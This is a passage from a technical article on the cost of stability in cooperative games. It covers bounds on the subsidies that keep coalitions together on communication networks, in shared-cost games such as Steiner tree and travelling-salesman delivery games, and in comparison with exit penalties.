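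Persien and colleagues also simulated these games on networks in which a few hubs have many connections. The subsidy hardly depended on the number of points in the network, because hubs keep most paths short. When the hubs were most dominant, about 60% of games needed no subsidy, but that share fell quickly as the connections became more evenly spread.

Bachrach and Porat had claimed that it is NP-hard to calculate the smallest exit penalty that would keep the players together in such a game. Aziz and Sørensen (2011), in *Path coalitional games*, showed that this was wrong by giving a polynomial-time algorithm, which also covers guards who charge for their services. They also connected the original game, where a group wins by opening a path, to a contest between a smuggler who chooses a path and an inspector who can check one link. Dividing the stable payments by their total gives the probabilities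 with which the inspector should check each link. In the mine example, the inspector should check each shipping line half the time, which catches the smuggler with probability ½. The inspector cannot do better, because the smuggler can choose at random between two routes that share no link. A network with more separate routes is harder to police, and it costs more to keep its owners together.

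## Communication networks: the subsidy when only connected groups can leave

In a flow game, the players own the links of a network. In an interaction network, the players are the points, and a link between two players means that they can deal with each other directly. Myerson (1977), in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, proposed that a group can act together only if it is connected, meaning that any member can reach any other through a chain of links that stays within the group.

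Suppose the three partners still earn 12 together and 10 in pairs, but A and C can deal with each other only through B, so the network is the line A–B–C. A and C can no longer leave as a pair, so a stable division only has to give at least 10 in total to A and B, and at least 10 in total to B and C. Paying 2 to A, 8 to B and 2 to C meets both conditions and uses only the 12 that the partners earn, so the sponsor saves the whole subsidy of 3 that was needed when every pair could leave.

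Myerson assigns a disconnected group the total value of its connected parts, while Meir and colleagues assign it zero. Both versions have the same stable payments, because a disconnected group receives at least its value whenever each of its connected parts does. The sponsor therefore has to check only connected groups, as *Average Tree Solution for Acyclic Graph Games* (2008) notes for the core.

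### Why a tree needs no subsidy

A tree is a connected network without cycles, such as a line or a star. Superadditive games on trees always have a non-empty core. Herings and colleagues (2008) trace this result to Kaneko and Wooders (1982) and Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992). Demange's *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* (2004) gave a simple way to find a stable division.

Any player can be the root, with the others below in a hierarchy. Each player heads a branch that consists of that player and everyone below them. Each player receives the value of their branch minus the values of the branches directly beneath it.

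If C is the root of the line A–B–C, A's branch is A alone, worth 0, so A gets 0. B's branch is A and B, worth 10, so B gets 10. C's branch is all three partners, worth 12, so C gets 12 − 10 = 2. If A is the root, A gets 2, B gets 10 and C gets 0. If B is the root, B gets all 12. All three divisions are stable, and so is their average, which gives B 10⅔ and the others ⅔ each. Herings and colleagues call it the average tree solution.

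The method works in general because the payments within any branch add up to the value of that branch. If t is the highest-ranked member of a connected group S, the branch that t heads consists of S and perhaps some complete branches that hang below members of S. So S receives the value of t's branch minus the values of those hanging branches. By superadditivity, this is at least v(S).

The seven firms from the section on superadditive games needed a subsidy of 4/3 of the prize when any of the seven winning trios could leave. If the firms can communicate only along a line from A to G, they need no subsidy. With G as the root and firms joining in order from A, the first group that can win is A, B and C. C therefore gets the whole prize, and the others get nothing. This is stable because every connected group that can win includes C. For example, the trio BDF now needs C and E to connect it.

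Demange uses this result to help explain why hierarchies are so common. A hierarchy lets only certain subgroups leave, so its members can always reach a stable agreement.

If the network contains even one cycle, a stable division is no longer guaranteed. For example, suppose the players on the cycle are split into three consecutive arcs, and a group wins if it contains at least two of them. Any two arcs form a connected group, so the game works like the majority committee of three and has a ratio of 3/2. Bousquet and colleagues cite the general result that all superadditive games on a network have a stable division exactly when the network has no cycles.

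The seven firms illustrate this if a link between G and A closes their line into a ring. The smallest connected groups that can win are then ABC, CDEF and FGA. Any two of these groups share one firm, but no firm is in all three. The sponsor pays least by giving ½ each to A, C and F, so the ratio is 3/2. The ratio is 1 on the line and 7/3 when every firm can deal with every other.

### Measuring how far a network is from a tree

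A tree decomposition arranges the players in overlapping sets, called bags, and joins the bags into a tree. It must meet two conditions:

- Every player is in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given player form a connected part of the tree.
- Any two players who share a link are together in some bag.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1. The treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The pathwidth is the smallest width among decompositions whose bags form a line.

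For the ring of seven firms, these five bags in a line meet both conditions:

DEF – DFG – DGA – DAB – DBC.

D is in every bag, and each of the other firms is in one bag or two neighbouring ones. Each bag has three members, so the width is 2. No decomposition of a ring has a smaller width, so both its treewidth and its pathwidth are 2. A tree has treewidth 1, because one bag for each link is enough. The definition subtracts 1 to produce this result. In a complete network, where all n players can deal with one another, some bag must contain everyone, so the treewidth is n − 1.

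Bags are useful because they separate the network. A connected group with members on both sides of a bag must also have a member in the bag.

Meir and colleagues proved in 2013 that the relative cost of stability, with the value of the best partition as the divisor, is at most the treewidth plus 1 and at most the pathwidth. The pathwidth is never less than the treewidth, so the second bound is lower only when the two widths are equal, as they are for a ring.

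These bounds don't depend on the number of players. With 10,000 players, the √n bound allows a ratio of 100, but if their network has treewidth 3, the ratio is at most 4.

### Paying one bag at a time

For simple games, Meir and colleagues prove the treewidth bound with a payment algorithm. It chooses one bag as the root and works towards it from the bags furthest away. At each bag, it checks whether some connected group of players from that bag and all the bags below can win. If so, it pays 1 to everyone in the current bag, then removes those players and everyone in the bags below. Otherwise it moves on.

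In the ring of seven firms, let DBC be the root. The algorithm starts at DEF, where D, E and F cannot win. At DFG it adds G, and the four firms still cannot win. At DGA it adds A, and the group FGA can win. It therefore pays 1 each to D, G and A, and removes all five firms it has reached. The remaining firms, B and C, cannot win. The total payment of 3, which is the treewidth plus 1, is stable but twice the true minimum.

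To prove that the payments are always stable, take any connected winning group and the first bag at which the algorithm removes one of its members. If the group has a member in that bag, that member receives 1. If it had none, the whole group would lie below the bag, since a connected group cannot extend past a bag without having a member in it. The algorithm would then have found the group at a lower bag and removed it there, so this bag would not be the first.

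The algorithm's total payment is at most k + 1 times what the best partition earns, where k is the treewidth. Each time it pays, it pays at most k + 1 players and removes a set of players that includes a winning group. These winning groups have no members in common, so if the algorithm pays m times, the players could win at least m prizes by working in separate groups. In a superadditive simple game, the algorithm can pay only once, because two separate groups cannot both win.

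If the bags form a line, the sponsor can pay one player fewer each time. The sponsor first pays 1 to anyone who can win alone and sets those players aside. Then, whenever a bag triggers a payment, the sponsor leaves out one member who is in no later bag. If there is no such member, the next bag contains all of this one, so the sponsor can skip this one. In the ring, G is not in the next bag, DAB, so only D and A are paid, and the total falls to 2, the pathwidth. A group that extends to later bags must include someone who is in both this bag and the next, and that player is paid. If a group doesn't extend further and the omitted player is its only member in the bag, it would either have won at an earlier bag or consist of that player alone.

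Meir and colleagues' version instead leaves out the newest members of the bag, which doesn't always work. Suppose that on the line A–B–C, A and B can win together, and so can B and C. Their version can then pay A and give B and C nothing, so B and C would gain by leaving together. The pathwidth bound is still correct.

### Games with more than one prize size

To extend the treewidth bound to all games, Meir and colleagues split a game into a simple game and a remainder, then repeat with the remainder until nothing is left. One step of their proof assumes that a winning group still wins after losing some of its members, which need not be true. Bousquet and colleagues later gave a more direct argument that avoids this problem.

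We work up the tree as before. The bags that contain members of a connected group form a connected part of the tree, so each group has a highest bag. At each bag, we find the group furthest below its value among those for which this bag is the highest. If that group is short by r, we pay r to every member of the bag. Each of these groups has a member in the bag, so each now has at least its value. A bag has at most k + 1 members, so the total payment is at most k + 1 times the sum of these shortfalls.

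We still need to find separate groups that could together earn at least the sum of the shortfalls. We go back down from the root, and at each bag with a positive shortfall that no chosen group passes through, we choose the group that set the shortfall there. When we reached this group's highest bag on the way up, it had already received at least the sum of the shortfalls of the lower bags it passes through, and it still needed r, the shortfall at that bag. Its value is therefore at least the sum of the shortfalls of all its bags. The chosen groups have no members in common, and between them they pass through every bag with a positive shortfall, so together they earn at least the sum of all the shortfalls.

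### Networks that reach the bound

A superadditive game on a network of treewidth 1 never needs a subsidy, but one on a network of treewidth 2 can have a ratio of 3. Meir and colleagues prove the second claim with a game that has three central players and three sets of seven outer players, one set for each pair of central players. Each outer player is linked only to the two central players in its set's pair. The members of each set form seven trios in the same pattern as the seven firms, so any two trios in a set overlap.

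A group wins if it contains a central player and one trio from each of the two sets next to that player. Two winning groups with the same central player share that player. Two with different central players each contain a trio from the set between those players, and these trios overlap. Two disjoint groups therefore cannot both win, so the game is superadditive.

Paying 1 to each central player is stable and costs 3. To see that nothing less is enough, take one central player and average the payments to the 49 groups formed from that player and one trio from each adjacent set. Each outer player in the two sets is in 3/7 of these groups, so

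(payment to the central player) + 3/7 × (payments to the two sets) ≥ 1.

Adding this up for all three central players counts each set twice. The payments to the central players plus 6/7 of the payments to the outer players must therefore be at least 3, so the total payment must also be at least 3. Similar networks with more central players reach the bound for every treewidth above 2.

The same 24-player network has pathwidth 3, so it reaches the pathwidth bound too. For pathwidth 2, large enough rings come arbitrarily close to the bound. If an odd number n of players form a ring and any connected majority wins, the ratio is 2 − 2/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows. The ratio is the same when all the players can deal with one another.

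The largest number of links that any player has gives no comparable bound. In 2011 Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia conjectured that the ratio never exceeds this number. The 2013 paper disproves the conjecture by placing a game that needs a large subsidy on a three-dimensional grid, where no player has more than six links. It replaces each original player with a cube of new players and joins every pair of cubes by a separate chain. A group wins in the new game if it contains the cubes for a winning group in the original game and the chains connecting them.

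This cannot lower the ratio. Any stable payments in the new game can be turned into stable payments in the old game without raising the total. Each old player collects what the corresponding cube receives, and one of the two players at the ends of each chain collects what the chain receives. Since the games based on projective planes have arbitrarily high ratios, so do games on networks in which nobody has more than six links.

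An example from Bousquet and colleagues shows the same with at most four links per player. The players form a grid with k rows and k columns, and k groups can win, where group i consists of everyone in row i or column i. Any two groups share a player, and no player is in more than two groups, so the total payment must be at least k/2. For a 10 × 10 grid, the ratio is therefore at least 5.

### Thickets and vine decompositions

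Bousquet and colleagues found a better measure than treewidth. A thicket is a collection of connected groups, any two of which share a member. Its hitting size is the size of the smallest set of players that includes at least one member of every group. The thicket number of a network is the largest hitting size of any thicket on it.

The seven trios of firms form a thicket if every firm can deal with every other. Every trio includes at least one of A, B and C, and no set of two firms has a member in every trio, so the hitting size is 3. A sponsor who had to pay each firm either the whole prize or nothing would need a total of 3, compared with 7/3 if it could pay firms a fraction of the prize.

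For games in which every group's value is a whole number, the packing–covering ratio is the smallest stable total in whole-number payments, divided by the most that the players can earn in separate groups. For any network, the thicket number equals the highest packing–covering ratio that a game on it can have. The thicket number is only an upper bound on the relative cost of stability, because requiring whole-number payments can raise the smallest stable total. For the seven firms, this requirement multiplies the relative cost of stability, 7/3, by 9/7, giving a packing–covering ratio of 3.

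A vine decomposition is like a tree decomposition, except that two linked players may be in neighbouring bags instead of the same one. Its width is the size of its largest bag, not one less as for a tree decomposition. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the smallest possible width equals the thicket number.

One half of the proof shows that the hitting size cannot exceed the width. The bags that contain members of a given group in a thicket form a connected part of the tree, and any two of these parts overlap because the groups share a member. When every two connected parts of a tree overlap, all of them share a bag. The players in that bag therefore include a member of every group. The payment method for general games also works on a vine decomposition, where it costs at most the width times the value of the best partition.

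On a tree, each player can have a separate bag, so the thicket number is 1. The payment method then gives the same division as Demange's. In a complete network, two bags, each with half the players, are enough, so the thicket number is n/2, rounded up. In a k × k grid, the columns can serve as bags, which gives a width of k. No smaller width is possible, because the groups made up of one full row and one full column form a thicket, and any set of fewer than k players misses some row and some column.

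| Network of 100 players | Treewidth + 1 | Thicket number | Highest ratio in a superadditive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 2 | between 1.98 and 2 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 11 | 10 | between 5 and 10 |
| Complete network | 100 | 50 | between 9.1 and 10 |

The thicket number is close to the highest ratio for the tree and the ring, and within a factor of 2 of it for the grid. It is far too high for the complete network, where the highest ratio grows only like the square root of the thicket number. Still, Bousquet and colleagues prove that the highest ratio on any network is at least a constant times some fixed power of the thicket number, using the fact that a network with a large thicket number contains the pattern of a large grid. They leave open the best power, but the complete network shows that it cannot be more than ½.

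### Later work on the thicket number

Graph theorists have studied the same number under another name. *On Strict Brambles* (Lardas, Protopapas and colleagues, 2022) calls a thicket a strict bramble. An ordinary bramble is looser, because two of its groups may have a link between them instead of a shared member, and the bramble number is the largest hitting size of any bramble. The paper independently proves that the corresponding number for strict brambles equals the smallest width of a vine decomposition. It also proves that deciding whether this number is at most a given value is NP-complete, so finding it exactly can take too long for a large network.

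The bramble number is the treewidth plus 1, not minus 1 as Bousquet and colleagues misprint it. For example, when two players are joined by a link, each player alone counts as a group, and the link makes the two groups a bramble. Hitting both groups takes two players, so the bramble number is 2, while the treewidth is 1.

The thicket number can be much smaller than the treewidth, but it can also be larger by 1. Four players who can all deal with one another have a thicket number of 2 and a treewidth of 3. If three players can all deal with one another, and each pair of them has a further contact who deals only with that pair, the six players have a thicket number of 3 and a treewidth of 2.

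Suppose that ten firms each have an office in each of the same ten cities, and that every office deals with its own firm's other offices and with the other firms' offices in its city. The offices of one firm form a complete network with a thicket number of 5, and so do the offices in one city. Kaul (2026) proves in *Treewidth of Products of Graphs with High Treewidth* that when two networks are combined in this way, the thicket number of the result is at least the product of theirs, so the network of 100 offices has a thicket number of at least 25. For a superadditive game among the offices, the √n bound of 10 is therefore tighter.

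### Fewer channels and who gains from them

Removing a link never increases the number of groups that could leave, so the subsidy stays the same or falls if the grand coalition still earns as much as before. But the number of these groups matters less than how they overlap. Seven players in a ring can form 43 connected groups, while seven in a star, where the other six are linked only to the player at the centre, can form 70. Yet in a superadditive game, only the ring can need a subsidy.

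A sponsor can remove only so many links, because the grand coalition must itself be connected. Seven firms that can all deal with one another have 21 links, and they need at least six to work together. Six links that connect all the firms form a tree, so the sponsor then needs no subsidy. Removing another link would split the firms into two groups.

Removing links also changes who gets the money. On the line A–B–C, B must receive at least 8 of the 12, compared with 5 of the 15 when all three partners could deal with one another. On the line of seven firms, C takes the whole prize, although it is no more useful than the others in winning the contract. An intermediary who contributes nothing could also take the whole prize if the firms could communicate only through it. A sponsor who restricts communication therefore saves money at the expense of the players on the edges of the network.

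The guarantee for trees also requires that each group's earnings not depend on what other groups do. According to *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games With Spillovers*, a hierarchy may have no stable division if groups benefit from one another's activities and a group that leaves expects everyone else not to react.

Calculating the exact subsidy is hard here even when the interaction network has treewidth 2, according to a proof cited by Meir and colleagues, although small treewidth made the calculation easy for some flow games. But a sponsor who finds a tree decomposition of width 2 knows, without further calculation, that a superadditive game on the network needs a subsidy of at most twice what the grand coalition earns.

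## Sharing a bill: how much of a joint cost the members can cover

Sometimes a coalition has a bill to divide instead of earnings. Let c(S) be the lowest cost at which a group S can provide for itself, and let p(S) now stand for what its members pay. A group breaks away if it would pay less alone than under the current division, so a division is stable if p(S) ≤ c(S) for every group S. The sponsor pays whatever part of c(N) the members don't.

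The cost recovery ratio is the largest stable total payment divided by c(N). A ratio of 1 means that no subsidy is needed, and a ratio of 0.75 means that the sponsor must pay a quarter of the bill. A lower ratio therefore means that the sponsor pays a larger share, which is the reverse of how the ratio for earnings works.

The counterpart of superadditivity is subadditivity. A cost game is subadditive if c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T) for any two groups S and T with no member in common. Groups that merge can still buy separately, so merging never costs them more. A cost game is monotone if adding members never lowers the cost.

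### Three hospitals and an X-ray machine

Bachrach and colleagues give the example of three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve one or two hospitals. An advanced machine costs $9 million and can serve all three, which is cheaper than buying two standard ones. But if the hospitals pay $3 million each, any two of them together pay $6 million and could save $1 million by buying a standard machine instead.

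No pair of hospitals will pay more than $5 million. The limits for the three pairs add up to $15 million, but this counts each hospital twice, so the three hospitals will pay at most $7.5 million in total. Charging each one $2.5 million reaches this limit. The sponsor must add the remaining $1.5 million, and the cost recovery ratio is 7.5/9, or about 83%. In the example, a mayor offers $3 million, twice what is necessary.

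In an anonymous cost game like this one, the members together can pay at most n times the lowest cost per head across all group sizes. For the hospitals, pairs have the lowest cost per head, at $2.5 million.

If an anonymous cost game is also monotone and subadditive, the recovery ratio is at least

n / (2(n − 1)) = 1/2 + 1/(2n − 2),

so the subsidy is always less than half the bill. To see why, let k be the group size with the lowest cost per head. If k is n, the members can pay the whole bill. Otherwise, groups of at most k members can serve everyone at a cost of no more than ⌈n/k⌉ × c_k, where c_k is the cost for k members. The members can pay (n/k) × c_k, so the ratio is at least n/k divided by ⌈n/k⌉. If k is at least half of n, then ⌈n/k⌉ is 2, and the ratio is lowest when k is n − 1, which gives the bound. If k is less than half of n, the ratio is more than 2/3, which is at least the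 bound for four or more members. With three members, k must then be 1, and the ratio is 1.

Bachrach and colleagues state this result without requiring monotonicity, but their proof uses monotonicity for the last, incomplete group. Suppose serving one member costs 100, serving two costs 1 and serving three costs 50. This game is subadditive, but the three members can together pay at most 1.5 of the 50.

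The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* give a small example that reaches the bound. Three people need tickets, and a €1 ticket admits up to two. The three must buy two tickets for €2, but no pair will pay more than the €1 its own ticket would cost, so together they will pay at most €1.50, or 75% of the cost. With more members, the worst case is a service that costs the same for any group that leaves somebody out, and twice as much for the whole group.

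### Covering the members with packages

Without anonymity, the members may be able to cover much less. A set cover game shows how low the ratio can go. A supplier sells packages, each of which has a price and serves a particular set of members. A group's cost is the price of the cheapest collection of packages that serves all its members.

Every monotone subadditive cost game is a set cover game in which each group is a package priced at the group's own cost. A group S can buy its own package for c(S), and no other collection of packages that covers S costs less. If two packages in such a collection overlap, we can remove the shared members from one of them without raising its price, because the game is monotone. Once no packages overlap, subadditivity means that a single package for all their members costs no more than the collection. Removing everyone outside S from that package cannot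 raise its price either, so the original collection costs at least c(S).

Suppose the supplier also sold fractions of packages, and a member was served once the fractions that included it added up to at least 1. For the hospitals, half a standard machine for each pair would serve everyone at a cost of $7.5 million. *Cost Allocation for Set Covering* (2024) notes that the most members can pay without any group preferring to leave is always the cost of the cheapest fractional cover. The recovery ratio is therefore the inverse of the integrality gap, which here is the cost of the cheapest whole-package cover divided by that of the cheapest fractional one. Bachrach and colleagues adapt this result from a 1999 paper by Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi.

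For a monotone subadditive game with n members, the recovery ratio is at least

1 / (ln n + 1).

The proof uses provisional charges, set in rounds. In each round, the group with the lowest cost per head is chosen from the members not yet charged, and each member of that group is charged that amount. By subadditivity, the costs of the chosen groups add up to at least c(N), so these charges cover the whole bill.

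Some groups may now pay too much, but there is a limit to how much. Take any group S with k members. When j of them are still unserved, serving just those j would cost at most c(S), by monotonicity. The next member of S therefore pays at most c(S)/j, since each round uses the lowest available cost per head. As j falls from k to 1, the payments from S add up to at most

c(S) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

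Dividing every charge by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n thus makes the charges stable. That sum is at most ln n + 1, so the members still pay at least the stated share of the bill.

| Members | Guaranteed share, anonymous game | Guaranteed share, any monotone subadditive game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 48% |
| 10 | 56% | 30% |
| 100 | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 13% |

For ten members, using the sum itself instead of the logarithm raises the guarantee from 30% to 34%. No formula can do much better for large groups. In one costly example, each member has a different non-empty set of letters chosen from k letters. Each non-empty set of letters also has a package, priced at 1, that serves the members whose sets share an odd number of letters with the package's set.

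With four letters there are 15 members, and each package serves eight of them. The four single-letter packages serve everyone, and any three packages leave out at least one member, so the bill is 4. But the members served by any one package will pay at most 1 in total. Each member is served by eight of the 15 packages, so all the members together will pay at most 15/8, or 47% of the bill. With ten letters there are 1,023 members and the bill is 10, but the members will still pay less than 2, so the sponsor must pay more than 80%.

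### Trees that connect everyone to a source

Many shared bills are for networks, and a network's structure can greatly reduce the subsidy. Suppose several towns want to connect to a power station, and each possible line has a price. The cheapest network that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. If a group of towns leaves, it must connect its members to the station without passing through other towns.

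These games never need a subsidy. Daniel Granot and Gur Huberman showed in 1981 that it is stable to charge each town for the first line on its path to the station in the cheapest tree. These charges pay for the whole tree. To check that a group S has no reason to leave, suppose it builds its own network at a cost of c(S), and the other towns keep the lines they pay for. Each of the other towns can follow these lines towards the station until it reaches either the station or a town in S. Everyone is therefore connected, so the combined cost is at least c(N):

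c(S) + p(N) − p(S) ≥ c(N).

Since p(N) equals c(N), p(S) is at most c(S).

The result is notable because, according to *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, the costs in these games are subadditive but generally not submodular. Submodularity is the strongest form of economies of scale and the counterpart of convexity for cost games.

The core can be empty if towns may also route lines through junctions that are not members. The cheapest network is then called a Steiner tree. Suppose there are three towns and three junctions, one for each pair of towns. Each junction can have a line to the station and to both towns in its pair, and every line costs 1. Any two towns can connect through their junction for 3. All three need two junctions and five lines, so the bill is 5. But no pair will pay more than 3, so the three towns will pay at most 4.5, and the sponsor must add 0.5.

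The members of a Steiner tree game can always cover at least half the bill. For any group of towns, walking around the group's Steiner tree visits every town and uses each line twice, so a spanning tree made of shortest routes between the towns costs at most twice as much. Halving the stable charges for the spanning tree therefore gives stable charges for the Steiner tree that raise at least half its cost. The share may be much higher. Bachrach and colleagues mention a method by Darko Skorin-Kapov that recovered at least 92% of the cost in every case tested.

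### Farmers who share a delivery round

The farmers who share a delivery vehicle play a travelling-salesman game, in which c(S) is the cost of the shortest tour that starts at the client, visits every farm in S and returns. The direct route from one place to another is never longer than a route through a third.

If distances are the same in both directions, the core is never empty with five or fewer farmers, but it can be empty with six. *On Approximately Fair Cost Allocation in Euclidean TSP Games* (1998) gives examples of empty cores even when distances are measured in straight lines on a map.

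Besson Niebles and colleagues describe a general way to put an upper limit on the subsidy. It uses a second cost game that never needs a subsidy and in which no group's cost is higher than its real cost. Any stable division of the second game's bill is then stable in the real game too, so the sponsor pays at most the difference between the two bills.

The second game can be based on spanning trees. Removing one leg from a tour leaves a spanning tree, so the cheapest spanning tree costs no more than the tour. Driving along every branch of that cheapest tree twice, and skipping places already visited, gives a tour that costs at most twice as much as the tree. The farmers can therefore pay at least half the bill.

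A better choice lowers the maximum subsidy to a third of the tour's cost. Any tour must enter and leave every set of stops that does not include them all, so it crosses the set's boundary at least twice. The Held–Karp relaxation allows fractions of legs, but the fractions crossing each boundary must still add up to at least 2. Toriello and Uhan (2013), in *On Traveling Salesman Games with Asymmetric Costs*, proved that the farmers can always pay the relaxation's full minimum cost. With symmetric distances, the shortest tour costs at most 3/2 times as much, so the farmers can pay at least two-thirds of it.

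A long-standing conjecture holds that the factor of 3/2 can be lowered to 4/3, which would limit the subsidy to a quarter of the bill. Known examples already reach 4/3 (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026, *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*), so this method could not give a lower limit. *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP* (Cook, Hougardy and Petrich, 2026) extends the exact checks of the conjecture for small numbers of stops. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when the best proven factor for symmetric distances was only about 10⁻³⁴ below 3/2. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026), from the same month, proves a factor of 89/64 for the case where distance means the number of links between two points in a network. This lowers the maximum subsidy in that case to about 28%.

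Besson Niebles and colleagues state the one-third limit for all travelling-salesman games, but the proof requires symmetric distances, and one-way streets can make the trip out longer than the trip back. Charikar, Goemans and Karloff (2006) showed that the factor for asymmetric distances is at least 2, so the Held–Karp method cannot guarantee that the farmers cover more than half. The best known upper bounds on this factor are much higher, although Vygen (2026) recently improved them in *Better approximation guarantee for Asymmetric TSP*. For a small association, the general guarantee for monotone subadditive games may be more useful. It ensures that ten farmers can pay at least 30%, whatever the road layout.

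### Checking only the complaints that farmers make

The semicore is the set of divisions that satisfy every single farmer and every group of all but one, the only groups that Besson Niebles and colleagues check in their simplified version. If it is empty, they show that the smallest subsidy that satisfies these groups is

c(N) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ c(N without j),

where the sum is over all farmers j. The reason is the same as for the three hospitals. Each group of n − 1 farmers pays at most its own cost, and adding up their payments counts every farmer n − 1 times. To reach the limit, charge each farmer the largest permitted total minus what the others would pay for a tour without that farmer. By subadditivity, nobody then pays more than the cost of delivering alone. (In some subadditive games this rule gives a member a negative charge. If the sponsor rules that out, the subsidy may have to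 be larger.)

The formula requires finding the shortest tour for all the farmers and for every group that omits one. Two simpler upper limits on the subsidy follow from it. The first is the largest amount that any one farm adds to the full tour. The second is the average cost of the farmers' separate round trips, leaving out the most expensive one. This second limit can be calculated without finding any tours.

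Suppose twenty farms are each 30 km from the client and the shared tour is 240 km long. Each separate round trip is 60 km, so a subsidy worth 60 km of driving is enough for the semicore. Preventing every possible group from leaving might take more, but never more than 80 km, a third of the tour. If the farms were close together and the tour were only 70 km, a third of the tour, about 23 km, would be enough both for the semicore and to prevent every possible group from leaving.

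Besson Niebles and colleagues report that the association and the local government used these results in their discussions. The real deliveries are more complicated, with several clients, a depot, limited vehicle space and fixed time windows.

### Why bounds on earnings do not give bounds on costs

One can turn any subadditive cost game into an earnings game by counting what each group saves by buying together:

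v(S) = (the sum of its members' separate costs) − c(S).

Each hospital would pay $5 million alone. Together, the three save 15 − 9 = $6 million, and a pair saves 10 − 5 = $5 million. This is the three partners' game with every amount halved, since the partners earned 12 together and 10 in pairs.

The subsidy is the same in both versions. A member with a separate cost of 5 who pays 2.5 saves 2.5. A group pays no more than its cost exactly when it saves at least as much as it could alone. The hospitals need total savings of $7.5 million, so the sponsor must again add $1.5 million.

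The recovery ratio, however, is measured against the bill, and the relative cost of stability against the savings. Suppose a smaller machine for a single hospital costs $4 million. The hospitals can still pay $7.5 million of the $9 million, so the recovery ratio remains 83%. But their savings fall to $3 million, and the relative cost of stability of the savings game rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Bachrach and colleagues use a similar pair of games to show that the recovery ratio does not determine the relative cost of stability of the savings game.

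Another conversion, called the dual game, charges each group the amount by which total earnings would fall if the group left. The dual has a non-empty core exactly when the original does, but the subsidies the two games need can be unrelated in size. Suppose three players earn 3 together and 1.5 each alone. The smallest stable total is 4.5 whether each pair earns 1.5 or 3. In the dual game, the players can pay 75% of their bill if pairs earn 1.5, but nothing if pairs earn 3, because each player's cost alone is then 0.

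The savings game is superadditive, so the square-root bound limits the subsidy to √n − 1 times the total savings. This is useful to the sponsor when the savings are small relative to the joint bill. If ten members would pay a total of $100 million separately and $95 million together, they save $5 million. The subsidy is then at most about $10.8 million, or 11% of the bill, while the general cost bound allows up to 70%. But if the joint bill were $20 million, the savings would be $80 million and the square-root bound would exceed the whole bill. The general cost bound would limit the subsidy to about $14 million.

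## Exit penalties and taxes compared with subsidies

A sponsor can pay a subsidy to make staying more attractive. An authority with power over the players can instead fine or tax those who leave, or cut the connections they would need. If a fine deters everyone from leaving, nobody has to pay it.

### Fining the group or each of its members

If the three partners split their 12 equally, each pair receives 8 and could earn 10 by leaving. A group penalty of 2, charged to any group that leaves, removes this gain, and so does a member penalty of 1, charged to each partner who leaves. No smaller penalty of either kind is enough, because under any split at least one pair receives 8 or less. A subsidy of 3 would also keep the partners together, without any penalty.

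In general, the group penalty is the smallest ε for which some division p of v(N) satisfies

p(S) ≥ v(S) − ε

for every group S smaller than N. For the member penalty, the condition is

p(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S|,

where |S| is the number of members in S. Game theorists call these two amounts the values of the strong and the weak least core. The terms usually come up in discussions of how to divide earnings, but here they are only prices for keeping the coalition together.

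### The subsidy is n times the member penalty

Suppose that a member penalty of ε is enough to hold some division of v(N) in place. If a sponsor gives every player ε more, each group S receives an extra ε|S|, which brings it up to at least v(S). Nobody then needs a penalty to stay, and the sponsor has spent nε. Conversely, suppose that a subsidy of Δ is enough. Taking Δ/n from every player's stable payment brings the total back to v(N) and leaves each group short by at most Δ/n per member, so a member penalty of Δ/n is enough. Therefore

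subsidy = n × member penalty.

Bachrach and colleagues credit this result to *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games* (Bejan and Gómez, 2009). The seven firms needed a subsidy of 4/3 of the prize, so the equivalent penalty is 4/21 of the prize per firm. Besson Niebles and colleagues prove the same equation for shared costs. The three hospitals needed $1.5 million towards their X-ray machine, so charging each hospital $500,000 for leaving would also keep them together. The twenty farmers never needed a subsidy of more than 80 km of driving, so an exit charge worth 4 km of driving per farmer would always be enough.

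The equation allows some players to pay others. Suppose either of two players can win a prize of 1 alone, and eight others contribute nothing. The subsidy is 1, so the member penalty is 1/10. But this penalty is only enough if each of the eight pays 1/10, which leaves the other two with 9/10 each. The eight accept this because leaving would also cost them 1/10 each. If the authority cannot make anyone pay in, the member penalty must be 1/2. Bachrach and colleagues show that in monotone games with this restriction, the subsidy is between 2 and n times the member penalty.

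### Bounds on the group penalty

A group that leaves has at most n − 1 members, so a member penalty of Δ/n never costs it more than (n − 1)Δ/n. A group penalty of that size is therefore enough, which means that

subsidy ≥ n/(n − 1) × group penalty.

A summary table in the 2018 paper misprints this factor as (n − 1)/n. The three-partner example reaches the bound, since its subsidy of 3 is 3/2 times its group penalty of 2. So does any simple game in which a group needs n − 1 members to win, because the subsidy is then 1/(n − 1) of the prize and the group penalty is 1/n of it.

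In a superadditive game, the subsidy is also at most √n times the group penalty. The proof uses the balanced weights from the square-root bound, which give the highest weighted sum, v(N) + Δ, and whose total is at most √n. Let ε be the group penalty and p a division that it holds in place. Each group receives at least v(S) − ε, so

v(N) + Δ − ε × (total weight) ≤ Σ λ(S)p(S) = v(N).

Δ is therefore at most ε times the total weight, and so at most √n × ε.

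If a small penalty is enough to keep the players together, this bound is much tighter than the general one. For example, if a hundred players in a superadditive game would stay together under an exit fee of 1% of v(N), they need a subsidy of at most 10% of v(N). The general bound is nine times v(N).

In a simple game, the group penalty depends only on the relative cost of stability, r. Dividing a set of stable payments by r gives a division of the prize in which every winning group gets at least 1/r, so a penalty of 1 − 1/r is enough. No smaller penalty is enough, because the best weights can all be placed on winning groups and add up to r, and the argument above then gives r − 1 ≤ rε. The subsidy, r − 1, is therefore exactly r times the group penalty.

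| Game | Subsidy | Group penalty | Member penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three partners | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Founder and three investors | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Seven firms | 4/3 | 4/7 | 4/21 |
| Projective plane with 91 players | 8.1 | 0.89 | 0.089 |
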